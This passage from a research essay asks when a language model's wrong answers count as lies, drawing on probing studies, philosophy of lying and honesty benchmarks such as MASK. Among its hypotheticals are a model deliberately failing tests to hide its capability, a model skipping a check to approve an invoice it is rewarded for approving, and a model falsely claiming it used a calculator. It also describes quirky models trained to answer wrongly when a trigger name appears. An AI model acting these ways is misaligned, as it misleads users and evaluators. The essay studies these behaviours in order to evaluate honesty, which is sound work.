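Hewitt and Liang's own remedy is a control task. They were probing ELMo, an older language model, for parts of speech. They also gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag and trained the same kind of probe to predict it. Since the tags mean nothing, a probe can succeed only by memorising them. A linear probe scored 97.2 percent on the real task and 71.2 on the control, while a small neural network scored 97.3 and 92.8. The network's score on the real task is much weaker evidence about ELMo, because the network could also memorise most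 of the random tags. The difference between a probe's two scores is called selectivity, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, still presents it as the check on a probe's accuracy.

Control tasks assume that success on random labels must come from the probe alone, an assumption that *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions. The paper's probe scored 74 percent on a control task. By that measure it would be the least selective of the probes compared, but other tests in the paper suggested the opposite.

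For multiplication, one could use a control that is as hard to compute as the real answer but that the model doesn't need. If the question is 4,837 × 6,291, the control could be the middle digits of 7,384 × 1,926, which is the same problem with the digits of each factor reversed. If a probe finds these as easily as the digits of the real product, the probe is doing the multiplication itself.

The best way to test whether the model uses a value found in its activations is to change the value and see whether the output changes. Goodfire did this with the sum that Llama used to name a month, and Brauer and colleagues did it with the activations over rows of dots. The result is harder to interpret when the model's answer is wrong. Suppose a probe finds 30,429,567 while the model answers 30,429,557. If changing the internal number changes the wrong answer by a matching amount, the model computed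 its wrong answer from the right one, which is strong evidence of an unstated answer. If the answer stays the same, the number may be a by-product that the model never uses. A further test would be whether changing the number affects other replies, such as whether the product is greater than 30,429,560.

### What probes find when models make mistakes

Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025), in *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, studied ordinary mistakes that a small model, Gemma 2 2B, made when adding three-digit numbers. They probed the activations at the equals sign, just before the answer, for the first digit of the correct sum. In the last layers, several kinds of probe identified that digit more than 90 percent of the time. They had chosen the sums so that the model got about half of them wrong, so the probes must have been right on at least about 80 percent of the model's mistakes.

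They also tested whether the probes were doing the addition themselves. At layer 5, probes could already read the digits of the two numbers with 88 to 100 percent accuracy, but they couldn't get the first digit of the sum until much deeper in the network. If the probes had been adding, they should have been able to get that digit in the early layers too.

This is good evidence that the deeper layers contain something about the correct sum, but it needn't be the finished sum. Take 368 + 457 = 825. The hundreds digits add up to 7, and the tens carry 1. If the model answers 725, its deeper layers may contain the 7 and some sign of the carry, which a probe trained on correct answers learns to add together. The model would then have the parts of the answer without having combined them. Sun and colleagues also think the probes probably refine partial, noisy information that the model doesn't fully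 convert into output.

The right answer can also be easy to find in the last layer when the model outputs a wrong one. In one test in *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), a model had to give one of about 50 candidate values. On the trials where it gave the wrong one, a linear probe on the final layer found the right one 73.9 percent of the time, 37 times the rate expected from guessing. The paper describes the value as "present but not used". A linear probe can do little calculation of its own, so this looks more like an unstated answer than the addition result does. It still isn't a lie, because a model can fail to use a value without anything in it aiming to mislead.

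Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, changed one set of activations in Llama 3.1 8B just before it answered. Over 25 tasks, this raised its accuracy from 46 to 85 percent, above the 69 percent it reached with written reasoning. This result is weaker evidence than it seems that the model already had the right answers internally.

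But the researchers got the new activations from the model's written reasoning on the same question. They copied activations from each point in that reasoning into the direct prompt, noted which ones led to the correct answer, and used that record to choose the direction in which to turn the model's own activations. The change thus brought in information from the reasoning and the answer key. When they used an average direction for each task instead, accuracy stayed at 46 percent. The changed model also wrote short intermediate steps when a question needed them, averaging about 19 tokens per question, so not all of its replies were direct answers. The experiment shows that the model can reach the right answer from a suitable starting point without long reasoning, but not that it had already found the answer in the unaided direct run.

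### When would an internal value count as a belief?

Even if a value is in the activations, the model may not believe it. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes four criteria for calling an internal representation belief-like. The criteria concern how a model might mark statements as true or false, and each can be met to a greater or lesser degree.

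*Accuracy* means that the representation is mostly right on questions where we expect the model to have true beliefs. Accuracy alone isn't enough, because many other properties correlate with truth in a test set. An earlier probe by other researchers was over 80 percent accurate on statements such as "Paris is the capital of France". When Herrmann and Levinstein added negated statements, such as "Paris is not the capital of France", its accuracy fell to between 40 and 60 percent, so it had evidently learned something other than truth.

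A representation is *coherent* if it is logically consistent and doesn't depend on wording. If a model represents the product as 30,429,567, it should also represent it as odd and as greater than 30,429,560. But a representation of what most Westerners believe can be about as coherent as a representation of what is true, so a coherent representation might be tracking popular opinion rather than truth.

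*Uniformity* means that the same method of reading a model's beliefs works across subjects, from cities to arithmetic. Herrmann and Levinstein include it partly for practical reasons, since it would let us read those beliefs on questions where we don't know the answer. They concede some weak evidence against it, since the direction that separates true from false statements can differ even between closely related kinds of sentence.

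*Use* means that the model relies on the representation to produce its output, as a person relies on a belief. Researchers can test this by changing the representation and seeing whether the model's answers get worse.

Accuracy is a difficult criterion to apply to answers that depend on reasoning. Herrmann and Levinstein apply it only where we can be confident that the model has true beliefs, and we lack that confidence when the model gets a product wrong. Training a probe on the correct products for such questions would assume that the model represents them, which is what the probe is supposed to test. It is better to train the probe on easier questions that the model answers correctly and then apply it unchanged to the harder ones. If it finds the right answers there, it is less likely to have learned them from its own training.

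### Models trained to answer wrongly

Mallen and colleagues had tested this kind of transfer in 2023. They fine-tuned eight models on each of their twelve datasets, producing 96 "quirky" models. Each one answered correctly when the prompt contained the name "Alice" but made errors when it contained "Bob". In the addition task, the model had to judge whether a stated sum was correct. When the name was Bob, it had to accept the sum only if the first digit of the result was one too high.

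The researchers trained linear probes on activations from Alice's prompts and applied them to Bob's. They scored the probes on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, and measured how much of the gap in score between truthful and untruthful contexts each kind of probe recovered. The best kind recovered 89 percent. When the probes were trained only on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and applied to the hardest quarter of Bob's, the best kind still recovered 75 percent, with a score of 0.79. A separate detector, trained only on Alice's easy questions, distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's with a score of 0.95.

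In the middle layers, probes trained on Alice's answers usually kept tracking the truth in Bob's prompts, but in later layers they sometimes tracked whatever the model was about to say. Someone who probed only the last layers could have concluded that the model had no correct answer internally when it answered as Bob.

These are the clearest examples of unstated answers, but the arithmetic ones are less surprising than they look. A network more or less has to work out the true sum to decide whether a result is that sum with its first digit raised by one. The geography questions are better evidence. When answering as Bob, the model had to say that a city was in the northern hemisphere if it lay east of the prime meridian, which doesn't require knowing whether the city really is in the north. The best kind of probe still recovered 92 percent of the gap on the harder geography questions. So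 the networks often still represented the truth even when they didn't need it for their answer.

Researchers still use quirky models. *MechELK* (2026) includes 1,200 quirky-model questions in its tests for finding latent knowledge, and *Split Personality Training* (2026) builds on this work by training a second persona inside the model to report what the model knows. In *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained a model to give hints about a secret word without saying it. Neither the training data nor the prompt stated the word, but the researchers recovered it both by questioning the model and by examining its activations.

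All of these models had the right answer by design. The quirky models could give it as Alice, and the model with the secret word needed the word to give hints. Success on such models shows that researchers can find an unstated answer when there is one. It doesn't show how often a model that gives an ordinary wrong answer to 4,837 × 6,291 has worked out the right one.

### Answers that come before the reasoning

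The opposite is also common, where a model writes out its reasoning although it could have given the same answer without it. The simplest test is to cut the reasoning short and ask for the answer. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) did this with a 175-billion-parameter model. On three sets of fairly easy science questions, the reasoning changed the final answer less than 10 percent of the time. On AQuA, a set of algebra problems, it changed the answer more than 60 percent of the time.

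Reasoning can change a model's answers without making them much more accurate. The model's answers depended more on the reasoning for LogiQA, a set of logic questions from a Chinese civil service exam, than for any other question set except AQuA. But the reasoning only raised accuracy on LogiQA from 42 to 43 percent.

Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Decoding Answers Before Chain-of-Thought*, trained linear probes to predict the final answer from the activations just before the reasoning began. They used five small models and four kinds of two-choice question. These are the results for Qwen 2.5 7B, with the probe scored on the scale where 0.5 is guessing:

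| Task | Percent correct, direct | Percent correct, with reasoning | Probe's score before reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting anachronisms | 75.2 | 87.0 | 1.000 |
| Logical deduction | 78.4 | 88.6 | 0.778 |
| Judging social behaviour | 87.0 | 86.4 | 0.998 |
| Plausibility of sports claims | 79.6 | 87.0 | 0.961 |

The probe did worst on logical deduction, as one would expect if the model works out those answers while it writes. On the anachronism task, reasoning raised accuracy by almost 12 points, yet the probe could predict the final answer almost perfectly before the reasoning started. Perhaps the model already had some right answers that it didn't give when it had to answer directly. But the direct and reasoning prompts had different instructions and examples, which may have affected accuracy, so this is only weak evidence.

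To test whether the models used what the probes had found, Cox and colleagues pushed the activations towards the opposite answer, which flipped the final answer in over half of cases by their count. Random pushes of the same size also flipped many answers, but fewer. Some models then invented false premises to support the new answer, while others reasoned correctly but drew a conclusion that didn't follow. Because the researchers kept pushing while the model wrote, the experiment shows that this direction in the activations influences the answer, but not that the answer was fixed beforehand. Pushing had little effect on the one model they tested that had been trained to reason at length.

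Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, studied two large reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B. At many points in the written reasoning, they tried to predict the model's final choice in three ways: using a probe, making the model answer on the spot, and having another language model check whether the text so far indicated an answer.

On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions that mostly require recall, the probe and the forced answers were often correct from the start, well before the text revealed the answer. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, all three methods started with low accuracy. They then improved at almost the same rate for DeepSeek-R1, while for GPT-OSS the text still lagged somewhat behind the other two. On MMLU, the probe's early accuracy also depended on model size. A probe on the full DeepSeek-R1 could predict the final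 choice early on, but a probe on a 1.5-billion-parameter version started near chance and improved sharply only in the second half of the reasoning.

This probe combined activations from many positions in the text and averaged 88 percent on MMLU. Linear probes on single tokens never got above 32 percent, where guessing would get 25. The combined probe might therefore have computed part of the answer itself. The forced answers are a useful check because the model produced them without any probe.

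The researchers call reasoning "performative" when the model keeps deliberating in writing after its answer is already readable. Goodfire's *Reasoning Theater*, a shorter account of the work, explains that the term isn't meant to accuse the models of deception. Training rewards correct final answers, so it does little to make a model stop writing once it has one. When the researchers stopped DeepSeek-R1 as soon as the probe was 95 percent confident, it kept about 97 percent of its original accuracy on MMLU and used 68 percent fewer tokens.

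The reasoning played very different roles in two of their examples. When a question asked what "New World Order" meant as a historical term, the probe predicted the model's final choice with more than 90 percent confidence before the reasoning began. The model still wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times. Another question asked for the output of a line of Python 3 code. The model leaned towards the answer for Python 2, more strongly as it wrote, until it identified the difference between the versions at step 38 and switched. An immediate answer would probably have been wrong, and nothing in the probe's readings suggests that the model had already found the right one.

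We can't tell these two cases apart just by seeing the model reason at length and then answer correctly. To find out whether an answer depends on the reasoning, we have to make the model answer the same question without reasoning.

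## Can a direct answer be a lie if the model has not worked out the truth?

Suppose a model reliably gets 4,837 × 6,291 right when it can reason in writing, but researchers find no trace of the product in its activations when it must answer at once. A user asks for the product, and the model immediately replies "30,429,557". The reply is false, and the user may well believe it. Whether it is a lie depends on what lying requires and on what the model believed when it replied.

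### What a lie requires

In *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2008), James Mahon gives the traditional definition of lying, which has four conditions: a person makes a statement, believes it to be false, addresses it to another person, and intends that other person to believe it to be true.

The second condition concerns what the speaker believes, so someone who sincerely says something false is mistaken but not lying. Mahon illustrates the condition with Jean-Paul Sartre's story *The Wall*, in which Fascist guards ask a prisoner, Pablo Ibbieta, where his comrade Ramon Gris is hiding. Ibbieta thinks Gris is with his cousins but tells the guards that Gris is in the cemetery, which happens to be true. On the traditional definition, Ibbieta has lied.

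Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, apply Mahon's definition to language models to separate lies from hallucinations, which are false statements the model doesn't know are false. They write situations in which a false answer could plausibly mislead someone, instead of checking separately whether the model intends to deceive.

*Lying and Deception* notes that philosophers disagree about whether a liar must intend to be believed. A witness who fears a violent defendant may give false testimony without wanting anyone to believe it, and many people would still say that she is lying. If we assume that a model intends the user to believe its answer, the remaining question is what the model itself believes.

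### The argument from missing belief

One can argue that the wrong product is not a lie as follows:

1. A statement is a lie only if the speaker believes, at the time of speaking, that it is false.
2. A model that could work out the product but hasn't done so doesn't yet believe that the product is 30,429,567.
3. So when such a model gives a wrong product directly, it isn't lying.

Whether a reply is a lie depends on what the model believes at the time of speaking. If the model answers 30,429,557 and then discovers its mistake by writing out the multiplication, its first reply doesn't become a lie. If the user then asks whether it is sure and the model repeats 30,429,557, with the correct working still in its context, the second reply may well be a lie.

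Some philosophers think the first premise is too strict. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Thomas Carson holds that a speaker can lie without believing her statement is false, if she doesn't believe it is true or thinks it is probably false. Seana Shiffrin holds that people lie when they assert something without qualification but have no view on whether it is true. An example is a mechanic who tells a customer that her brakes are fine without having looked at them. On these wider definitions, a model with no belief about the product could lie by stating a number as fact.

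One objection to the second premise is that the model tacitly believes the product, because it follows from things the model already knows. This is plausible for 12 + 9 but not for a long multiplication, and it would also make some honest mistakes lies. Suppose a pupil multiplies 4,837 by 6,291 in her head, gets 30,429,557, and hands it in hoping that the teacher will accept it. If she tacitly believed that the product was 30,429,567, she would presumably also believe that her answer was false. She would then meet all four of Mahon's conditions for lying. One could reply that a lie requires a belief that plays some part in what the speaker says. On that view neither the pupil nor the model lies, because a belief they could have only after doing the multiplication correctly plays no part in their answers.

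The premise fails when a model has already worked out the right answer internally but not stated it, as the quirky models of Mallen and colleagues often seem to have done. The argument doesn't cover these cases.

### How a model can know that 12 is wrong

Even if both premises are true, the conclusion doesn't follow. The first premise is about what the model believes about its own statement, while the second is about what it believes the right answer to be. Let $x$ be the product, $n$ the number that the model states, and $B$ "the model believes that". A lie requires the belief on the left, but the second premise only denies the belief on the right:

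$$B(x \neq n) \qquad\qquad B(x = 30{,}429{,}567)$$

A model can have no idea what the product is and still believe that it isn't 12. If the model answers "12" to mislead someone, it lies.

People can also lie without knowing the truth. Ibbieta didn't know where Gris was, since he was wrong about the cousins. Or suppose a resident doesn't know where the station is but knows there is only a lake to the north. If she tells a tourist that the station is to the north, she is lying.

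Ren and colleagues define a lie as a statement that differs from the model's belief, made with the intention that someone accept it. This definition works well when the model has its own answer. But if the model has no answer for the product, it has no belief about its value to compare with "12", even though it knows that "12" is wrong.

Several quick checks can show that an answer to a multiplication problem is wrong without the full calculation. The table applies three of them to four wrong answers.

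| Stated product | Right size? | Ends in 7? | Multiple of 9? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | No | No | No |
| 30,429,568 | Yes | No | No |
| 30,419,567 | Yes | Yes | No |
| 30,429,657 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The first check is easy, because two four-digit numbers multiply to at least a million. The second uses only the last digits of the factors. Since 7 × 1 = 7, the product must end in 7. The third relies on the fact that a number is a multiple of 9 exactly when the sum of its digits is a multiple of 9. The digits of 6,291 add up to 18, so it is a multiple of 9, and so is any whole number multiplied by it. The digits of 30,419,567 add up to 35, which is not a multiple of 9, so it can't be the product.

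The last number in the table, 30,429,657, is the right answer with two digits swapped. The swap doesn't change the sum of the digits, so the check with 9 can't detect it, but a check with 11 can. The two factors leave remainders of 8 and 10 when divided by 11. Multiplying these gives 80, which leaves a remainder of 3, so the right answer must also leave 3, but 30,429,657 leaves 5.

With enough checks of this kind, a model would have the product. Two different numbers with the same last digit and the same remainders when divided by 9 and 11 are at least 990 apart. If a model had the product's last digit, both remainders, and an estimate within 495 of the product, only one number would fit.

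Each check is a small calculation, so a model may be able to do one it hasn't done. If it could add up the digits of 30,419,567 but hasn't, that check hasn't yet led it to believe the number is wrong. Checking the last digit takes much less work, so a model that can't multiply 4,837 by 6,291 directly may still be able to reject 30,429,568 at once. If it rejects that number when someone neutrally proposes it, and then gives it to a user it has a reason to mislead, it is lying about the product even though it has never worked it out.

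A model might do this to hide how capable it is. Giving an answer that is certain to be wrong is easier than giving one that is certain to be right, so a model trying to fail a multiplication test only has to get every last digit wrong. Aiming for a particular score is harder because the model has to know which questions it would otherwise get right, as Barkan, Black and Sourbut point out in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025). Suppose a model aims for 50 percent and thinks it can answer 80 percent of the questions, but can answer only 50 percent. It would deliberately fail three eighths of the questions it thinks it can answer and score about 31 percent. Barkan and colleagues expect current models to fall far enough below their target scores for evaluators to notice.

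The case is less clear when a model has narrowed down the product but has to guess the rest. Suppose it knows that the product is between 30.4 and 30.5 million, ends in 7 and is a multiple of 9. That leaves 1,111 numbers. If it has no reason to prefer any of them and picks one, its answer is almost certainly wrong, though it can't rule that number out. Someone who holds one of 1,111 lottery tickets is in a similar position, and philosophers disagree about whether she believes that her ticket will lose or only thinks it very likely. Their disagreement doesn't matter on Carson's definition of lying, since thinking that the statement is probably false is enough.

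### Presenting a guess as certain

Now suppose the model picks one of the 1,111 numbers and adds "I am certain of this". The number is wrong unless the model is very lucky, and the claim to be certain is false even if the number is right. If the model believes that it is guessing, then by the traditional definition of lying it lies about its confidence, whatever it believes about the number.

A bare "30,429,657" only implies confidence, and implying something false isn't lying on Mahon's definition. In one of the encyclopedia's examples, John asks Mary whether she has seen her former boyfriend Valentino this week. Mary replies that Valentino has been ill for two weeks. This is true, but she had a date with him the night before, and she is trying to deceive John without lying. Shiffrin's view is stricter about guesses and counts it as a lie to state a number without qualification when the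 speaker has no opinion on it.

How much confidence a bare number implies depends on the setting. When Greenblatt told models to reply with just the number, they had no room to express doubt, so the lack of a caveat didn't amount to a claim of certainty. A contestant in a quickfire quiz doesn't lie by guessing either. A bare number implies more confidence when a user is about to pay an invoice based on it and the model is free to say that it is unsure.

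We might call the model's confident guess a bluff, like that of a student who bluffs her way through an oral exam. She makes her position look stronger than it is, as a poker player does when she bets heavily on a weak hand. The poker player isn't lying, because her bet isn't a statement about her cards and the other players know that she may be bluffing. The model is more like the student, who makes statements that the examiner expects her to mean. But the student may not believe that her answer is false, and she probably hopes that it is right.

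### Declining to find out

A model may also skip the working to avoid learning the answer. Suppose a company asks a model to check an invoice for 4,837 machines at $6,291 each and rewards it for every invoice it approves. The invoice gives a total of $30,419,567, which is $10,000 too low. The model has no limit on how long it can reason, but it suspects a mistake and expects that working out the total would confirm it, so it immediately replies that the total is correct.

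The answer is false here, but deliberately avoiding a belief is not the same as having it. On the traditional definition, the model doesn't lie about the total if it only thinks the total might be wrong. On Carson's definition, it lies if it thinks the total is probably wrong. In *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a patent case, the US Supreme Court held that a defendant is wilfully blind to a fact if she believes it is highly probable and deliberately avoids learning of it. Courts can then treat her as if she knew. We may likewise hold the model as responsible as a liar without saying that it believed the total was wrong.

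The approval also implies that the model checked the sum, as the company asked it to. If an auditor asks whether the model checked and it answers yes, that answer is much more clearly a lie than the approval was.

A missing calculation is weak evidence of this motive, because models are bad at deciding when to reason. Cao, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Know When They Know, but Do Not Act on It*, had nine models rate their confidence before and after solving problems. The models were usually more accurate when they were more confident, but they didn't consistently reason for longer when they were less confident. *MIRROR* (2026) reports that 13 of 16 models systematically failed to act appropriately on what they knew about themselves. So a model that approves the invoice without checking may have misjudged how much reasoning it needed. There would be better evidence of avoidance if, for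 example, the model did the multiplication when the company rewarded it for finding mistakes but skipped it when the company rewarded approvals.

### Claiming work that never happened

In a third case, the model replies, "I multiplied this out on a calculator and got 30,429,567", although it used no calculator. The number is right, perhaps because the model remembered it or computed it within a few forward passes, but the account of the work is false. The false account can mislead a user even when the answer is correct, because she may skip her own check or trust the model too much next time.

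A lie can be easier to establish when a model falsely claims to have used a calculator than in the other cases, because the model doesn't need to do any arithmetic to know that the claim is false. The text in front of it contains no call to a calculator. The same is true if it falsely claims to have written out the steps. But if the software deletes the model's reasoning between turns, the model may not be able to tell whether it did the work earlier, so a false claim about it could be an honest mistake.

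Claims about unwritten work are harder to judge. If a model says it multiplied the numbers "in its head" column by column, it may have little access to what its layers did. When Cox and colleagues pushed models' activations towards the opposite answer, some models invented false premises to support that answer. The answer a model has to justify can therefore shape its explanation, and the model may not believe the explanation is false.

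The philosopher Harry Frankfurt's essay *On Bullshit* describes a kind of speech that seems to fit some of these claims. For Frankfurt, a liar cares what is true because she wants to lead people away from it, while a bullshitter doesn't care whether what she says is true, as long as it serves her purpose. A model may write "I have double-checked this" because it sounds reassuring, whether or not it has checked anything.

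Frankfurt's notion fits the wrong product less well. A guess like 30,429,657 has the right size and the right last digit, which would be unlikely if the answer had nothing to do with the truth. The model seems to have worked out part of the answer and guessed the rest. The notion fits the model's expressions of confidence better. If a model claims to be certain just as often when it is wrong as when it is right, those claims are indifferent to the truth in a sense that researchers can measure.

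### Can models tell beforehand what they will get right?

A model that says it is certain lies about its confidence only if it believes it is unsure, so it matters whether models can tell, before they answer, which questions they will get right. Researchers test whether a model gives higher confidence scores to those questions. They usually measure this by the chance that a question the model gets right has a higher score than one it gets wrong, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. They also test calibration, which is whether a model that gives itself a 70 percent chance of being right is right about 70 percent of the time.

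In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, an early Anthropic study, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) trained models to predict, from a question alone, the probability that they would answer it correctly. They called this probability P(IK), for "I know", and compared it with the share of the model's sampled answers that were right. Models trained only on trivia also predicted, to some extent, which arithmetic and programming problems they would solve, but their probabilities were poorly calibrated on those tasks. P(IK) rose when the prompt included a helpful hint for a word problem. The paper also measured P(True), the probability a model gives that an answer it has been shown is correct. A model that is bad at predicting whether it will get 4,837 × 6,291 right might still give a low P(True) to an answer that ends in the wrong digit.

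Most of the more recent models overstate their chances of solving a task when researchers simply ask them. Barkan and colleagues asked Llama, GPT and Claude models how likely they were to solve each of 1,140 Python tasks, with reasoning switched off so that they couldn't solve a task before rating it. All of them were overconfident, though most could rank the tasks better than chance. *MIRROR* found that all 16 of its models were also overconfident on tasks that combined two subjects, with average confidence above 73 percent and accuracy below 54 percent. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that 11 models were most overconfident on hard tasks and underconfident on the easiest.

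There is some evidence that this overconfidence is sincere. Barkan and colleagues offered models a series of contracts that paid a dollar for solving a task and cost a dollar for failing. They chose the tasks so that each model could solve about half. Even after several failures, the models expected to succeed more than half the time. But their decisions to accept or decline were roughly rational given the probabilities they stated, so the models seem to act on these estimates and not just profess confidence. A model that puts its chance of getting 4,837 × 6,291 right at 95 percent, acts accordingly and tells a user that it is sure is overconfident but probably not lying. It probably is lying if it tells the user that it is sure after putting its chance at 10 percent when asked neutrally.

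A model can also rank problems well by how likely it is to solve them but give confidence figures that are far off. Cao and colleagues asked models for a "feeling of knowing" score before each of 100 problems and forbade any calculation at that stage. Gemini 3 Flash scored 0.82 at distinguishing problems it would solve from those it would not, but its confidence differed from its success rate by 47 percentage points on average. The gap for Claude Sonnet 4.6 was 13 points. Gemma 4 could hardly distinguish the problems it would solve, scoring 0.53 on the same measure as Gemini's 0.82.

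A model's activations often contain more information than its statements about whether it will answer correctly. In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) trained linear probes to predict success from six models' activations at the end of trivia questions, before the models had written anything. The same probes predicted success on simple arithmetic with scores of 0.78 to 0.86. For five of the six models, stated confidence was a much worse predictor, but Llama 3.3 70B's stated confidence scored 0.91, better than its probe. On GSM8K, a set of word problems that take several steps, the probes scored only 0.50 to 0.60, so they could not reliably predict whether a model would get through a longer calculation.

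Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, tested ten small open models on multiple-choice questions that the models had to answer directly. Before any retraining, the models' stated confidence was almost unrelated to their accuracy, with a correlation of 0.04, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Yax and colleagues then retrained copies of the models, with an added probe, to predict the original models' accuracy. The correlation rose to 0.73 on topics left out of the training. This shows that a model can learn to make such predictions, but not that the original model was already making them.

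What the copies had learned depended on the subject. On topics far from their training, their predictions followed the model's consistency more closely than its accuracy. For a question with $M$ options, Yax and colleagues defined consistency as

$$\text{consistency} = 1 - \frac{H}{\log M}$$

where $H$ is the entropy of the model's choice, which measures how evenly it spreads its probability over the options. Consistency is 1 if the model always picks the same option and 0 if it is equally likely to pick any of them. A model that picks the same wrong option every time has a consistency of 1 and an accuracy of 0. On medical questions, the predictions of one retrained model, Qwen3.5-9B, had a correlation of 0.94 with consistency and 0.81 with accuracy. On kinds of arithmetic that were new to it but close to its training, its correlation with accuracy was 0.99.

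Training may teach a model to notice when it is wavering between answers, but not when it gives the same wrong answer every time. If it gives a different product each time, it could learn from that variation that it is guessing. But a model that always gives the wrong product 30,429,557 may have no sign of the mistake, and its claim to be certain would be sincere.

A model may also be able to predict that it can work out an answer it doesn't yet have. In *Knowing Before Saying*, Afzal, Chechik and colleagues (2025) trained probes to predict, before a model wrote any reasoning, whether that reasoning would lead to the right answer. Across three sets of maths problems and two models, the probes were right 60 to 76 percent of the time, against 50 percent for guessing. In one sample of algebra problems, Llama 3.1 8B solved 43 percent only with written reasoning and 7 percent both with and without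 it. So a prediction that the model would succeed usually didn't mean it already had the answer. If a model like this says "I can work that out", the statement may be true even though the model hasn't yet computed the answer.

Results seem harder to predict from the question when a model reasons more. Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, probed GPT-OSS-20B, an open model with three levels of reasoning effort. From the lowest level to the highest, its accuracy on maths rose from 87 to 92 percent, but a linear probe's score fell from 0.78 to 0.64. We would expect this if the outcome depended more on what happened during the reasoning. But a more complex probe still scored 0.76 at the highest level, so some of the information was probably still there but harder to extract.

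Some of this foresight may only be a sense of which questions are hard for everyone. In the experiments of Afzal and colleagues, a separate classifier that read only the text of the prompt came within 2 to 7 percentage points of the probes. Kadavath and colleagues compared two similar models and found that each was somewhat better at predicting its own success than the other's, which suggests a little self-knowledge. But *Do Vision-Language Models Know Their Own Visual Weaknesses?* (2026) reports a less encouraging result for models that also process images. After training three of them to predict their own accuracy, the researchers asked which of two unfamiliar kinds of task each would do better on. The models chose correctly in 48 to 68 percent of pairs, whereas picking the task on which other models were more accurate on average gave the right answer in 94 to 98 percent.

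## How should a test of honesty label these questions?

Most tests of honesty compare a model's answers to the same question with and without a reason to answer falsely, and treat the answer given without pressure as the model's belief. Testers can't just ask the model what it knew, because models judge their own abilities poorly and a model that lied in its answer might lie about that too. With a long multiplication, whether a wrong answer counts as a lie can depend on whether the model may reason before it gives the unpressured answer.

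### How existing tests fix what a model believes

Each item in Ren and colleagues' MASK benchmark concerns a fact with a known value, such as the 2020 US poverty rate (11.4 percent). A pressure prompt gives the model a reason to misstate the fact, for instance by asking it to continue a draft that contains falsehoods. Neutral prompts ask about the same fact three times, and on yes-or-no items two indirect questions check whether the model's other answers are consistent with these. Another language model extracts the value asserted in each reply. If the neutral answers agree, MASK treats them as the model's belief, and a pressured answer that differs from it counts as a lie. If the neutral answers conflict, or the model says it doesn't know, the item is classed as "no belief" and nothing the model says about it counts as a lie.

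This category would protect a model that gives a different product each time it has to answer immediately. But MASK also lets models think before they state their beliefs. The documentation for a public version of *MASK* includes a belief question that ends "After thinking through your reasoning, please respond with yes or no". Some of the models Ren and colleagues tested, including DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, also reason by default.

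This probably does little harm in MASK itself, because models recall most of the facts or read them in the prompt. But the same procedure could give badly wrong results for multiplication. Suppose the model can write out its working when asked the belief question, but may reply only with a number when pressured. The test would then record a belief that the model formed while answering the belief question.

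Cooney and colleagues advise researchers not to change a model's beliefs while checking them. They think starting the model's reply with "The answer is" may be harmless, but adding part of the answer could give the model a belief it didn't have. Letting it work out the whole product changes its beliefs much more. They also require that a model know it is lying in the context where it lies, and point out that some earlier tests accept a belief the model holds in any context. Under that looser rule, if a model answered a question correctly once after written reasoning, every wrong direct answer it gave to that question would count as a lie.

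Beliefs can also differ between contexts for causes unrelated to reasoning. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, describe telling Google's Gemini in its instructions that it was Qwen, a model from another company. They found it very hard to get Gemini to drop the claim, and concluded that the instructions had probably changed what it believed about itself. A test that relied on Gemini's usual answer would wrongly label its claim to be Qwen as a lie.

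### Remove the pressure and nothing else

Hollinsworth and colleagues define belief relative to a context $C$, which is everything that comes before the model's response. Suppose $C$ contains some pressure $P$ to deny a statement $s$. Let $\tilde{C}$ be the same context with the smallest change that removes $P$. If the model denies $s$ in $C$ but asserts it with high probability in $\tilde{C}$, they conclude that it believed $s$ in $C$:

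$$\text{denies } s \text{ in } C, \quad \text{asserts } s \text{ in } \tilde{C} \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \mathrm{Bel}_M(s \mid C)$$

They count any reasoning before the response as part of $C$. If the pressured model had to answer an arithmetic question at once, $C$ contains no working, and the smallest change that removes the pressure doesn't add any. Giving the model a thousand tokens to reason in would be a second change, and the two answers might then differ because of the reasoning and not the pressure. So researchers have to use matched conditions, comparing a direct answer under pressure with a direct answer without it. In the notation $K_c$, a wrong direct answer contradicts something the model knew only if $K_{\text{direct}}\,p$ is true.

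Hollinsworth and colleagues accept two other kinds of evidence for belief. One is clear evidence for $s$ in the context, which a model has once it has written out the product. The other is that the model, through training, predicts some body of text so well that it must have internalised $s$. This second kind is easy to misapply to arithmetic, because a model can predict worked multiplications very well by carrying out one step at a time, without having the products in advance.

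Matching conditions takes more than switching off the reasoning. Suppose the pressure is a paragraph after the question saying that the company rewards the model for every invoice it approves. Deleting that paragraph could make the model worse at the sum, because the paragraph, like filler, gives the network more positions to compute on. The paragraph might also distract the model into getting the sum wrong without lying. It is safer to replace it with a paragraph of the same length, on the same subject and in the same place, that says the reward doesn't depend on the answer. The worked examples and the required format should also stay the same.

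### What a mismatch costs

The choice of label matters for many questions. Claude Opus 4.5 solved 45.2 percent of competition problems directly and 90.6 percent after reasoning. At those rates, it would solve at least 454 out of 1,000 such problems only with reasoning.

Now suppose that someone puts the model under pressure to answer falsely and makes it answer at once. To keep the sums simple, assume that:

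- the model can solve with reasoning every problem it can solve directly;
- it lies on 20 percent of the problems it can solve directly and answers the rest of them correctly;
- its answers to all the other problems are honest mistakes.

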